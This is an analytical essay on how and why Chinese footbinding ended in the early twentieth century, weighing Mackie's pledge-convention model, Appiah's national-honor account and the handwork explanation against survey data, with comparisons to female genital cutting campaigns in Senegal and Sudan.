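# The end of Chinese footbinding as a precedent for rapid coordinated norm change

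## What footbinding was and how quickly it ended

Footbinding was the Chinese custom of wrapping a young girl's feet so tightly, and for so many years, that they stayed small and changed shape. It began around the tenth century, spread from the imperial court to most of the Han Chinese (China's ethnic majority), and disappeared in the first half of the twentieth century. In many places the change took about one generation. Scholars disagree about why it ended so quickly. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, credits public pledges that broke a marriage convention. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah credits a new sense of what brought the nation honor, and a group of anthropologists points to the falling value of the handwork that girls did at home. People who hope for other quick changes in values, including a few writers on artificial intelligence, have cited the end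 of footbinding as a precedent. Its value as a precedent depends partly on exactly what ended and when.

### The practice

Binding usually began when a girl was about five or six, though Mackie gives six to eight and Conlon (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú*, gives three to six. In *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips 2018), elderly village women reported that their binding began at about age five on average, and their mothers had bound the feet of nearly nine in ten. The mother bent the four smaller toes under the sole, forced the sole toward the heel, and wound a cloth, kept on day and night, around the foot so tightly that it could not grow forward.

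In the most admired form, the "lotus" foot, years of pressure broke the toes and the arch and left a foot about ten centimeters long. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen, Gates and colleagues, 2012) also describes a milder form, which villagers called "cucumber" or "half-sloping" feet, where the toes were bent under the sole but the arch stayed intact. A woman with this form could remove the binding and, after a painful transition, walk much as if her feet had never been bound. Full unbinding was disastrous for a woman whose arch was broken.

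The pain was worst in the first six to ten years. Mackie lists ulcers, paralysis and gangrene among the complications, and repeats an estimate that perhaps one girl in ten died. That estimate is hard to check because researchers could interview only survivors. About 24 percent of the bound women in Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips's data remembered an infection.

By the Ming dynasty (1368–1644) footbinding was normal, and Mackie cites an 1835 estimate that 50 to 80 percent of women had bound feet, depending on the place. *The Shaping of a Gender Norm* (Fan and Wu, 2023) maps the practice as most common in the north and much rarer in the south, especially in the Pearl River Delta. The Hakka, a Han subgroup, and the Manchus, who ruled China from 1644, hardly practiced it. Bossen and Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, interviewed thousands of rural women and found it very common among poor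 villagers too, contrary to older accounts that it skipped the poorest, whose women had to work in the fields. Bossen and Gates put the nineteenth-century total at nearly 200 million women, but admit that any such estimate involves much guesswork.

Mackie finds it clear from the historical record that families said they bound a daughter's feet to secure her a proper marriage. One woman told Bossen and Gates that her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field when she was seven, hit her when she cried, and said that no one would want her with big feet. Her mother then made her walk home and sit down to spin. Brown and colleagues collected more mixed answers. The women most often cited custom or tradition, and 35.7 percent linked binding to marriage, some with the saying "no footbinding, no marriage."

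The saying was false for these women. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2018), the anthropologist Melissa Brown noted that about two-thirds of the women in the surveys had ever had bound feet, and only about a third still had them when they were getting married, yet 99 percent married. This is good evidence about the last generation but weaker evidence about earlier ones, because a girl with natural feet (the reformers' term for feet that were never bound) had an easier time marrying once many other girls had them too. Letters from missionaries suggest that in the 1890s she could have real trouble finding a husband. In one, printed in Little's *Anti-Footbinding* (1899), an American missionary at Kalgan, in the far north, wrote that a Mr. McKee, who ran a mission school in Datong, worried that no boy there would accept a bride with large feet even if his parents were willing. The missionary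 was herself trying to arrange a marriage for a fourteen-year-old pupil, and offered the chosen young man, who had rather wanted a wife with small feet, about two and a half pounds toward the betrothal money. At a mission school in Hangzhou, however, nearly all the graduates married Christian men.

### Societies, edicts and bans

The Manchu court opposed footbinding long before there were societies against it. Mackie reports that the court tried to abolish the custom in 1665, with frightening penalties, and again by edict in 1847, but failed both times. It is unclear how hard the court tried, because other accounts describe the seventeenth-century measure as a proposal that it soon withdrew, and mention an imperial condemnation in 1838 that was not enforced. Influential scholars also criticized the custom through the nineteenth century, to no visible effect.

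Organized opposition began in mission churches and schools. The Hangzhou school required unbound feet from its opening in 1867. The first antifootbinding society followed in 1874 in the southern port of Xiamen, then called Amoy by foreigners. Histories differ over who founded it. Mackie credits local missionaries, and TRC Leiden's *Chinese Lotus Shoes* names one of them, the Rev. John MacGowan. *Christian Women and the Development of Nascent Feminist Consciousness in Nineteenth-Century China* (2023) instead credits nine illiterate working-class Chinese women who met in a London Mission church. These accounts are compatible, since a missionary could easily have convened a group that the women then ran. The women held meetings twice a year through the 1870s.

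The society's lasting contribution was the pledge. According to Mackie, it borrowed the idea from the American temperance movement, whose members promised to give up alcohol. Parents promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. A group of parents who make these promises publicly is a pledge association. In Mackie's theory, much of the pledge's effect comes from the second promise, because it provides husbands for the girls with unbound feet.

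Not every pledge barred sons from marrying women with bound feet. Asia Harvest's *Anti Foot-Binding Societies* reproduces a mission report describing more than 120 signatures from Christian women and inquirers who had unbound their own feet. They promised not to bind the feet of their daughters or daughters-in-law, which covered a young bride only once she was in the household.

In April 1895 Alicia Little, the wife of a British merchant, started the Natural Foot Society in Shanghai. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips date it to 1898, but Little's account and Miao's *The Social Participation of the “Memsahibs” in Late-Qing China* (2011) both give 1895. The founders were Western women married to diplomats, merchants and other prominent foreigners, and Little wrote that none of her committee could read Chinese. They began by reprinting a poem by a Chinese woman from Hangzhou, then one by another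 Chinese woman. After much anguish, they had their first tract translated into classical Chinese so that educated men would not despise it. At a meeting the movement held in Chongqing, in the far west, the Chinese women present agreed that binding was useless but thought it could only be given up gradually.

Chinese reformers had formed societies of their own in 1883 and 1895, but these collapsed under local opposition. The Anti-Footbinding Society, which had its headquarters in Shanghai from 1897, lasted and eventually claimed 300,000 members. China's population in 1900 was about 450 million, so fewer than one person in a thousand belonged. If pledges changed what most families did, it was by example or in places where members lived close together.

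In 1898 the reformers Kang Youwei and Liang Qichao helped persuade the Guangxu emperor to ban footbinding, arguing among other things that it shamed China before the West. The court soon rescinded the ban. After the Boxer Rebellion, an antiforeign uprising that foreign armies defeated, the court issued a new edict against footbinding in 1902, though Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips date the renewed ban to 1905. By 1908, according to Mackie, leading public opinion had turned against footbinding, and a committee of Chinese women took over the Natural Foot Society.

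The republican government banned footbinding next, probably in 1912, the date Mackie gives. Some chronologies say 1911, the year the revolution broke out, but the republic began only in January 1912. Mackie adds that the ban succeeded in many places, though it cannot have succeeded everywhere, because later governments kept issuing new ones. The warlords Yan Xishan, in Shanxi, and Feng Yuxiang, in Hebei and Henan, were among the rulers who sent soldiers to suppress binding or inspectors to fine families.

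### How fast it ended

Suppose every family in a county stopped binding on the same day. The share of girls with bound feet among those then reaching the age of five or six would drop to zero at once. The share among all living women would hardly change at first, then fall over fifty years or more as older women died, or faster if they took their bindings off. So the share of each birth cohort that ever had bound feet measures the end of new binding, while the share of living women with bound feet also depends on deaths and unbinding. Either share can change before or after the law does.

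The most quoted figures mix the two. They come from Tinghsien (now Dingzhou), a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Beijing, where the sociologist Sidney Gamble published data in 1943. In Mackie's summary, the population of Tinghsien went from 99 percent bound in 1889 to 94 percent in 1899 and zero in 1919. This can't be literally true, because nearly all the women alive in 1899 had bound feet, and they had not all died or recovered by 1919. According to EncycloSearch, the underlying sample covered more than 500 families in 1929, and binding was almost universal among the women over 40. A woman of 40 in 1929 was born in 1889, so Mackie's years are almost certainly years of birth.

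Read that way, 99 percent of the women born up to about 1889 had bound feet, 94 percent of those born around 1899, and none of those born from 1919 on. The change is still as strikingly fast as Mackie says, from near-universal to nothing in twenty years, but it happened later. Girls born in 1899 reached binding age between about 1904 and 1907, and nearly all of them in Tinghsien still had their feet bound, a decade after the Natural Foot Society began and some years after the edict of 1902. The practice collapsed between then and the mid-1920s, both before and after the republican ban.

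The best figures come from Taiwan, which Japan ruled from 1895. Japanese officials counted both women with bound feet and women who had released them in the censuses of 1905 and 1915, which MCLC's *Footbinding as Fashion review* quotes as the only systematic accounting of footbinding ever produced. The main figure, which Conlon also gives, is that the share of adult women with bound feet fell from 68 percent in 1905 to 11 percent in 1920. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu 2021) applies these percentages to adult women in one passage and to women of the Hoklo, the island's majority group, in another. The difference matters a little because Taiwan's Hakka women almost never bound their feet.

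Here parents began to stop binding their daughters' feet before most grown women unbound their own. At first the colonial government avoided a ban for fear of a backlash, and worked through newspapers, school visits and societies run by local doctors and businessmen. By 1905 parents had begun to listen. Cheng and colleagues find that 75 to 80 percent of women in their late twenties and older had bound feet, against 67.9 percent of those aged 16 to 20 and 54.6 percent of girls aged 11 to 15. But only 0.7 percent of women who had ever had bound feet had unbound them. Ten years later 63.1 percent had. Most of the famous drop therefore came from grown women and older girls taking off their bandages, rather than from parents deciding not to bind a small child's feet.

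The government outlawed the binding of girls in 1915. Conlon writes that the ban also forced women who were already bound to unbind, and describes the process as traumatic. But Cheng and colleagues write that adult women could legally stay bound, and attribute much of the unbinding to the demand for women's labor in the sugar fields. Because the two censuses were ten years apart, they cannot show whether women unbound steadily over the decade or mostly around the time of the ban. A colonial state with schools, inspections and a detailed census backed the change, and no Chinese government of the time had anything comparable across the mainland.

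On the mainland, footbinding ended first in the cities. People in the coastal cities seem to have stopped binding their daughters' feet during the first two decades of the twentieth century, but Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips point out that the evidence comes from reports of the time and that no survey confirms it. They left the coast out of their own research because binding had stopped there so early that few women who had experienced it were still alive.

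Footbinding ended later and much less uniformly in inland villages. Bossen and Gates found that it survived there into the 1920s and 1930s, through famines, rebellions and the fall of the empire. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, using 7,683 interviews from Sichuan and eleven other inland provinces, found a general decline across birth cohorts from 1900 to 1950, with wide differences between counties. Of the women born before 1943, 57 percent had ever had bound feet, if only briefly. Among the mothers of women in the eleven provinces outside Sichuan, the figure was 90 percent. The two samples do not match exactly, but they suggest that footbinding declined steeply within a generation, though it was still far from over.

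Women in these villages often unbound their feet only temporarily, when an inspector was due or the Japanese army was approaching, and bound them again once the danger had passed. Some kept their bindings for decades. Brown and colleagues describe a woman they call Ms. Wang, born in 1926 in a township two days' walk from the city of Hankou. Her uncle bound her feet when she was about eight, more than twenty years after the republic banned the practice. She took the bindings off for good only under the Communists, when she had to work in the fields under collective farming.

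## Mackie's account: a marriage convention broken by pledges

Mackie, a political scientist, argues that footbinding was a convention, meaning a practice that people follow because they expect others to and would drop if enough others did. He combines a history of how binding became a condition of marriage with a model of how pledges ended it. The model could be right even if the history is wrong.

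### How binding became a condition of marriage

Mackie's history starts with the emperor, who kept several thousand women and wanted to be sure that their children were his. Bound feet made the women easier to guard because they could barely walk. Families just below the court then bound their daughters' feet to win them places in the palace. As those daughters married upward, they left a shortage of brides in their own rank, and families from the next rank down bound their own daughters' feet to fill it. The custom spread down to the poorest families who could afford it. Feet also got smaller because each family tried to outdo its rivals.

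The evidence for how footbinding began is thin. The first clear record is an eleventh-century poem praising a palace dancer, and Mackie suggests, only as a guess, that slave traders first bound girls' feet to stop them running away. Mackie and LeJeune (2009) write in *Social Dynamics of Abandonment of Harmful Practices* that the details of the origin need not be exactly correct. This seems right, because the rest of the argument requires only that families at some point came to expect bound feet in a respectable bride.

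Once binding was expected for marriage, no family could safely stop alone. An ordinary man with one wife had no harem to guard, and he would have been better off with a healthier wife who could do more work. But his parents took natural feet as a sign of an unfaithful woman, and a girl's parents knew it. Mackie cites the missionary Justus Doolittle, who reported in 1865 that some Chinese thought the custom useless but felt obliged to follow it for the sake of a proper marriage.

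Mackie sees the same trap in female genital cutting, the removal or injury of girls' external genitals for nonmedical reasons, which is common in parts of Africa. In a 1980 survey of university students in Somalia, 60 percent of the 70 women wanted to abolish cutting, yet 66 percent planned to have their own daughters cut. At least a quarter of the women therefore held both views.

False beliefs help keep such a practice going. Mackie describes beliefs that people cannot revise because they think testing them is too risky. To find out whether a daughter with natural feet would marry, a family had to risk her marriage. Mackie adds that people may eventually forget that any alternative exists. This second point fits China less well, because Han families could see Manchu women with natural feet, though not what would happen to a girl with natural feet among the families their own children would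 marry into.

Mackie compares this to a theater audience. The tallest people take the front row and stand up to see better, so everyone behind them has to stand as well. Most people now see no better than before, and their legs hurt. Long after the tall people have left, the audience is still standing, because anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. But if a whole column of people sits down together, they get a poor view and a rest, which they may prefer to standing. They then have a reason to persuade the columns next to them to sit too.

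### Why the type of game matters

The audience is playing a coordination game, which has two or more stable outcomes and in which each person does best by matching what others do. Choosing which side of the road to drive on is the standard example. Sweden moved all its drivers from the left side to the right on one morning in September 1967, and a driver who had switched alone before then would have crashed.

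Mackie and LeJeune rank the four possible outcomes for a family deciding about genital cutting, and the ranking also applies to footbinding. The best outcome is that nobody binds, followed by binding when others don't, and then by everyone binding. The worst is having the only daughter with natural feet. A family that expects the others to stop therefore wants to stop too.

If the top two outcomes changed places, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each family gains by binding its daughter whatever the others do, though all would be better off if none did. A family would still want to bind its daughter after everyone else had stopped, perhaps to win her a richer husband, so a pledge would always need policing. In a coordination game, a pledge needs to hold only until enough families have joined.

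### The three tactics, with numbers

The reformers told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet and that China was losing face because of the practice. They also explained the advantages of natural feet and the harm of binding, and organized pledge associations. Mackie uses a diagram to show how these tactics worked together. Its curves have no numerical values, so the numbers here are only illustrative.

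Let *x* be the share of other families in a marriage market who choose natural feet. Suppose binding is worth 2*x* to a family, and natural feet are worth 10*x* − 4. Natural feet become more valuable as *x* rises because the daughter has more possible husbands. Binding becomes slightly more valuable too, because a bound daughter has fewer bound rivals. A successful education campaign lowers the value of binding to 2*x* − 1 and raises that of natural feet to 10*x* − 2.

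| Share of others with natural feet | Binding, before | Natural feet, before | Binding, after | Natural feet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | −2.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 8 |

Before the campaign, a family that stops binding on its own gets −4 instead of 0. The critical group, *k*, is the smallest number of families who are better off switching together than if everyone kept binding. Every family gets 0 when all bind, and families with natural feet get 0 when 10*x* − 4 = 0, so *k* is 40 percent of the market. The tipping point, *t*, is the number of families with natural feet beyond which every remaining family is better off switching too. Binding and natural feet are equally good for a family when 2*x* = 10*x* − 4, so *t* is 50 percent.

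Suppose 40 percent of families pledge. They have reached *k* but not *t*, so the other 60 percent still prefer to bind. If the campaign then succeeds, the choices are equal when 2*x* − 1 = 10*x* − 2, and *t* falls to 12.5 percent. The 40 percent who have pledged are well above that, so everyone else follows.

Neither tactic would have been enough on its own here. With the campaign but no pledges, a lone family would still get −2 from natural feet and −1 from binding, so no family would stop binding. Mackie allows that education alone could end a convention if it made natural feet better even for the first family to try them. He expects the usual case to be harder, and advises reformers to measure changes in attitude, because behavior may not change until the marriage market tips. This advice is sensible if he is right, but it makes a failing campaign hard to tell from one that is about to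 succeed.

### What keeps the pledgers to their word

In this example, the temptation to break the pledge shrinks as more families join but disappears only at *t*, whereas Mackie writes that it disappears once the group reaches *k*. Before the campaign, at 40 percent, a family that keeps its promise gets 0, but it gets 0.8 if it binds its daughter while the other pledgers keep their word.

Between *k* and *t* the pledgers are in a prisoner's dilemma among themselves. At 45 percent, each gets 0.5 by keeping the promise and could get 0.9 by breaking it, but if they all broke it they would be back at 0. Something other than the marriage market has to keep them to their promise. Mackie names a candidate when he says that breaking a public promise damages a family's honor and that church congregations enforced the first pledges. In the example, the loss of honor must outweigh a gain of 0.8 from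 breaking the promise at *k*, but only until the campaign works. After that, natural feet are ahead by 2.2 at the same 40 percent.

This is plausible for a congregation whose members all knew one another's daughters, but less obviously so for a national society scattered across many cities. Mackie doesn't give the share of any local marriage market that pledged, so readers can't tell from his article whether a real group ever reached *k*.

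The promise about sons may matter more than the diagram shows. Mackie draws the value of binding as rising with *x* because bound women become scarcer, but if 40 percent of families refuse brides with bound feet, a bound daughter also has fewer possible husbands. If these effects cancel out and binding is always worth 0, then *k* and *t* are both 40 percent, and Mackie's claim is exactly right.

### Mackie's reply on modernization

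Mackie argues against the obvious rival explanation, that footbinding faded along with other old customs as China modernized, because other marriage customs changed much later and more slowly. In an early-1980s survey of city dwellers, parents had arranged 54 percent of the marriages made between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 20 percent of those made between 1950 and 1953. But he dates the end of footbinding in the cities to between 1895 and 1912. He also notes that Doolittle thought only poverty kept binding from becoming universal, and asks why people would give it up just as they could better afford it.

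This is a good argument against a vague appeal to modern life, but a weaker one against a particular economic change, which might affect footbinding well before it affected who chose a girl's husband. It also relies on evidence from the cities. Mackie's 2000 chapter, *Female Genital Cutting*, went further and said that binding had ended for the vast majority by 1911, which the village surveys contradict.

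### Did bound feet lead to better marriages?

In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, Melissa Brown and colleagues tested part of this account using interviews with 7,314 rural women. Almost 5,000 of the women came from ten counties in Sichuan, and the rest from the north, center and southwest. They included only first marriages, and only birth cohorts in which at least half the girls had ever had bound feet. For each woman, they compared her parents' household with her husband's, scoring each household two points for owning land and one each for a house and a draft animal.

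About 31 percent of the women married into a wealthier household, 22 percent married into a poorer one, and nearly half stayed at the same level. Women whose feet were still bound at marriage were more likely to marry up in Sichuan, but not in the other regions. Even in Sichuan, five of the ten counties showed no link between bound feet and marrying up for any of the three kinds of property.

This counts against the idea that binding was a reliable way to marry up in the early twentieth century, but its implications for the convention theory are less clear. If every girl has bound feet, none of them gains an advantage. The theory does imply that a girl without bound feet should do worse, and outside Sichuan she apparently did not. But most of these women married after 1925, when many marriage markets may already have tipped away from binding.

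Sichuan is the only region with data on earlier marriages. Most women who married there between 1907 and 1924 still had bound feet, so Mackie's account implies that women without bound feet should have been at their greatest disadvantage then. But they were less likely to marry down in those years than later. This counts against the account, though families who could risk leaving a daughter's feet unbound that early may have been unusual in other ways.

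### The pledges in Senegal

Mackie ended his 1996 article by predicting that pledge associations would help end genital cutting in Africa. According to Kiderra's *It Takes a Village or 10*, Mackie sent the article to 25 international agencies and none replied. In 1998 he read in a newspaper that villagers in Senegal had publicly given up cutting.

The villagers had not heard of Mackie's theory. Women in Malicounda Bambara, a village of about 3,000 people, took a basic education course run by Tostan, a nongovernmental organization, and persuaded the rest of the village to renounce female genital cutting in July 1997. In nearby Keur Simbara, people said they could not stop without consulting their relatives in ten other villages. Two men spent eight weeks visiting those villages, and in February 1998 thirteen villages with 8,000 people made a joint declaration. Mackie takes the consultation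 as support for his theory, because the people of Keur Simbara wanted agreement from the families they married into. By Tostan's count, which Kiderra reports, more than 7,000 communities in eight countries have since made declarations.

But declarations are only promises. Diop and Askew (2009), in *The effectiveness of a community-based education program on abandoning female genital mutilation/cutting*, compared villages that had the program with villages that did not. Cutting among daughters aged ten and younger fell significantly where women had direct or indirect contact with the program, but not in the comparison villages. This is better evidence than a count of declarations, although it depends on what mothers told interviewers. Ball, in a digest of the study for the Guttmacher Institute, notes that the changes in attitudes and behavior contributed to a mass declaration in 2002. So part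 of the change came before the pledge, and the study cannot separate the effect of the pledge from the effect of the education.

Diop, Moreau and Benga (2008), in *Evaluation of the long-term impact of the TOSTAN programme*, found that many villages stopped cutting after their declarations, but that the lack of follow-up was a large obstacle. They recommended more support for villages and families that had stopped. If a village had passed its tipping point, it should have needed little help to avoid returning to cutting.

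Mackie has changed the theory in response to such cases. In 2000 he added peer pressure as a separate cause, since some girls begged to be cut to be like their friends. He and LeJeune later argued that either a marriage convention or a social norm backed by rewards and punishments, or both, can sustain cutting. By the time Kiderra interviewed him, he was calling a declaration a high point in the process, not its end. These changes make the theory more realistic but harder to refute. They also help with the problem of broken pledges, because people in Malicounda said they would identify and punish anyone who went back to cutting.

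### The missing threshold in Sudan

If families must follow the same practice to marry, a community should settle at nearly universal cutting or at almost none. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, the working version of an article *Science* published in 2015. In their simple model, a successful marriage adds *b* to a family's payoff, cutting subtracts *c*, and a marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice. The community tips toward abandoning cutting when the share of families who cut falls below (*b* + *c*)/(2*b*). If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, the threshold is 60 percent, and any mixture above or below it is unstable.

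The team studied about 2,300 girls starting primary school in 45 communities in Gezira, a state in Sudan. They did not want to rely on parents, who might hide that they had their daughters cut. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks, so photographers took pictures of the girls' feet. Doctors also asked each girl during her school medical exam whether she had been "purified," the local word for cutting.

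One community had a cutting rate of 100 percent. The other 44 were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't. A statistical model in which every community had its own rate fit the data far better than one with two types.

A community might still contain two groups, one that cut its girls and one that did not, each marrying only within itself. Efferson and colleagues therefore tested the unspoken attitudes of 2,260 adults by measuring how readily they associated cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two groups with opposite norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, a later account by members of the team, adds that other researchers reached similar conclusions with different data from 13 West African countries.

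These results are strong evidence against the simple convention theory in Gezira. Marriage prospects may still matter, because every community had some families who said they would refuse a match over cutting. The results also leave open whether pledges work. Efferson told Dewedar, a science journalist, that the team had not tested any interventions. In a University of Zurich summary, Vogt worried that a declaration may simply gather the families who were already inclined to stop, without persuading the others.

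The footbinding survey allows a rough version of the Sudan test for China. In nine of the eleven northern counties, more than 65 percent of girls born between 1925 and 1929 had their feet bound at some point. Among girls born in the next five years, the share was 50 percent or less in all but one of the eleven. That drop looks like tipping, but the pattern in Sichuan does not. In all ten counties there, the share was still at least 40 percent among girls born in the early 1920s, and in several it rose for a while before it fell. However, a county contains many marriage markets, and if each tipped suddenly in a different year, the county would show a gradual decline.

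### Milder forms

In Mackie's account, families either bind or don't, but many real families chose something in between. Jindani and Young (2023), in *The dynamics of costly social norms*, model a custom with several forms, each more burdensome than the last. People bear the burden of the form they choose, plus social disapproval if it is milder than what others do. The parameter lambda measures how much people care about disapproval.

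Jindani and Young prove that if people condemn a small departure almost as harshly as a large one, compromise is pointless, and when lambda falls the custom either stays as it is or collapses completely. If people tolerate small departures, it can fade through milder forms. In their example, three people follow a form with a burden of 2, and a milder form has a burden of 1. When lambda falls from 2 to 1, the first person to choose the milder form bears its burden of 1 plus about 0.67 in disapproval. The total is less than 2, so the others follow, and eventually all three give up the custom.

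Jindani and Young class the end of footbinding as a sudden collapse, like that of dueling in Britain. But they rely largely on Mackie for how fast it ended, so their classification is not independent support for his account. Some villages look more like their other case, gradual decline. Women in Fujian told interviewers that their mothers had bound their feet without breaking the arch, just for the mother-in-law to see, and that the bindings came off for good around the time of the wedding. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether this was a harsher custom fading away or an old local variant.

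The model also weakens Mackie's reply on modernization, because in it a slow, general change can end a custom suddenly without any pledges. Suppose binding does a family 2 units of harm, and disapproval for stopping alone does 3 times lambda. As city life and new kinds of work slowly reduce lambda from 1 to 0.7, every family keeps binding, because disapproval still does more harm than binding. Just below 0.67, the first family stops, which makes stopping easier for the next, and soon nobody binds. The speed of footbinding's end is therefore not enough to show that pledges caused it.

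## Appiah's account from national honor, and the economic challenge

Even if a small push can tip a marriage market, we still need to explain why the push came in the 1890s, after critics of footbinding had failed for centuries. In *The Honor Code* (2010), Kwame Anthony Appiah explains it by honor, which he defined in a Big Think interview as an entitlement to respect governed by some code. He calls the end of footbinding a moral revolution, meaning a large, rapid change in moral behavior, and compares it to the end of dueling in Britain and the abolition of the slave trade.

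### From ridicule abroad to brides at home

Appiah concludes that a better moral argument cannot have ended footbinding, because Chinese critics had made the moral case long before the 1890s and hardly anyone had acted on it. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replies that the reformer Kang Youwei did have new arguments, namely that women with bound feet bore weak children and that China needed strong children to compete with other nations. This is a fair correction, but it does little to weaken Appiah's account, because both arguments are about China's strength and standing, not about what binding did to girls.

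In Appiah's account, footbinding ended because educated men came to see their country differently. After Japan defeated China in 1895, many of the literati, the men who had passed the examinations for government office, decided that China had to learn from the West. Kang told the emperor, "There is nothing which makes us objects of ridicule so much as footbinding." Other reformers pointed out that nobody bound feet in the time of Confucius, which made giving it up look less like a surrender to foreigners.

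The London Review of Books' review of *Cinderella's Sisters*, the historian Dorothy Ko's book on footbinding, supports this part of the story. Reformers began to condemn whatever Westerners, especially missionaries, criticized most in Chinese life, including opium, prostitution and footbinding. Someone who cared only about the girls' pain would have had little reason to group footbinding with opium.

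In the last step, the change spreads from the literati to everyone else. Once enough of these men wanted brides with natural feet, families who hoped to marry their daughters to them had to stop binding, and families of lower status copied them. Appiah calls this a "cascade downwards of unbinding," the reverse of how the custom had spread. This step has the least evidence, though the village survey in *Economic correlates of footbinding* gives it a little support. Outside Sichuan, the odds that a girl had bound feet were only about a quarter as high if her mother had some education, after adjusting for county, birth year and wealth. But fewer than 4 percent of mothers had any education, and the families of those who did may also have had more contact with towns.

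### Honor is separate from morality

Appiah told Maynard, in *How to stamp out evil*, that "honor is not part of morality; it can be aligned with it, or not." Dueling is his clearest example. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington, then prime minister, fought the Earl of Winchilsea because the code of a gentleman required it, even though dueling violated English law and Christian teaching. Reformers therefore have to change which behavior the code rewards with respect, but they do not have to make people care more about morality.

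Appiah also distinguishes being respected from being entitled to respect. The financier Bernie Madoff won a great deal of respect by giving away money that was not his, but he was never entitled to that respect. Appiah says the literati wanted the world to think well of China for having done the right thing.

Krause (2011), in *The Honor Code by Kwame Anthony Appiah*, doubts that Appiah's evidence shows this. Appiah defines honor to include self-respect and a principled code, but the part of Kang's memorandum he relies on is about ridicule. Kang also mentioned the girls' suffering, but it was not his main point. On this evidence, the motive looks more like concern for reputation than honor. The difference matters because people can protect a reputation by hiding what they do, as village women did when they took off their bindings for an inspector and put them back on afterward.

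### Where honor and convention meet

Mackie's account needs something like honor in two places. First, his model allows for a small cadre who find binding far worse than their neighbors do and can therefore organize in smaller numbers, but it does not explain where such people come from. A humiliated elite is a plausible source. Second, family honor has to keep families to their pledge until the marriage market tips. Appiah evidently saw the two accounts as compatible, since he relied on Mackie's work for a magazine article on social change, according to Tostan, whose village program in Senegal Mackie studied.

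Mackie and Appiah still disagree about what moves an ordinary family. Mackie thinks news of foreign customs matters mainly because parents learn from it that natural feet are possible, and then act for the sake of their children's marriages. Appiah thinks foreign contempt is itself a reason to act. But one daughter's feet make no visible difference to a country's reputation, so a father who cares about China's honor could still bind them and leave the sacrifice to others. National honor can therefore explain why someone campaigns or founds a society better than it can explain why a farmer would risk his daughter's marriage.

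Appiah's later book, *Making Change* (2024), suggests an answer by stressing movements that give their members an identity, as abolitionism did in Britain. A man who thinks of himself as an opponent of footbinding shames himself if he binds his own daughter's feet, whatever the effect on China. This brings the theory closer to how the pledge associations worked, since their members could see who had kept the promise.

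In Appiah's account, change starts with high-ranking men, while in Mackie's it can start in any group large enough to supply its own brides and grooms. The first anti-footbinding society in Xiamen fits Mackie's account better because it began among Christian converts rather than the elite.

### Criticisms of *The Honor Code*

Harvey (2011), in *Analysing honour*, complains that Appiah names none of the Chinese women who campaigned against footbinding. In Appiah's cascade, women stop binding because literate men no longer want the result, and women's own education plays no part. Chinese women did so much in the anti-footbinding societies that this is a serious gap in a theory about who changed the honor code.

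Harvey's second objection is that the Empress Dowager Cixi felt no shame about footbinding. In 1898 she overthrew the reforming emperor, and Kang fled to Japan. Four years later her government issued its own edict against the custom, but Harvey thinks she was trying to keep a weakened dynasty in power. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books also writes that Kang's memorandum played no part in the edict. Both are probably right about the court, but this weakens Appiah's argument only if the edict did much to end footbinding. His argument depends more on what educated families did at home.

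Another charge, that the book treats the edicts as the end of footbinding, seems too harsh, since Appiah cites Mackie's figures for Tinghsien, the rural area south of Beijing, and says that the practice disappeared in most places in a generation. In the magazine article, which Big Think's *How to Change Society* quotes, he even presents the figures correctly as years of birth. A better criticism is that he leaves no room for other causes. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books calls the book's explanations monocausal, and for footbinding the most important cause Appiah leaves out is the value of girls' work.

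### The case for the handwork explanation

Kang and his ally Liang Qichao argued that binding weakened China by taking women out of the economy, and Liang's picture of women with bound feet as parasites became the standard view. In Harvard Gazette's *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011), the anthropologist Laurel Bossen doubts that rural families could have managed without women's labor and argues that women with bound feet kept working. She says mothers needed their "willful, playful" daughters to sit still and learn to spin, wind, twist and weave fibers, for the family's clothes and for sale when the harvest was poor. Binding made running around painful, so it kept the girls in place. According to this handwork explanation, binding held girls to sedentary work and ended when factory goods made that work worth little.

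Bossen and Gates based their case on two datasets, one covering about 5,000 elderly women and the other 1,943 further interviews, from sixteen counties altogether. They found that girls who did handwork for income had 2.144 times the odds of having bound feet as girls who did not. Where girls earned money from textiles, new bindings also continued for about five years longer. Binding declined as factory textiles arrived at every site, including Ding county, the Tinghsien of Mackie's famous figures. Historians know Ding for its experiments in mass education, but Bossen and Gates attribute the decline there to industry too.

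The mechanism also explains why footbinding ended at such different times in neighboring places. Railroads, dredged rivers and better roads brought factory thread to some county markets years before others. Some women told interviewers that raw cotton had come to sell for more than the thread they could spin from it, so a girl who spun all day lost money. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips add that the link between binding and spinning goes back at least one generation before the women they interviewed. Among the interviewees' mothers, 47 percent of those with bound feet had spun, compared with 34 percent of those without.

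They also tested the main rival explanation, that government bans ended footbinding. If bans had stopped families from binding, women with natural feet should have been more likely to remember hearing of a ban as girls. About two-thirds of the women who answered had heard of one, but this was practically unrelated to whether a woman had ever had bound feet (*p* = 0.957).

This result is weaker than it looks because the daughters did not make the decision, and nobody could ask the parents who did. A girl with bound feet also had reason to remember a ban if an inspector had once come to fine her family. The two effects could cancel out.

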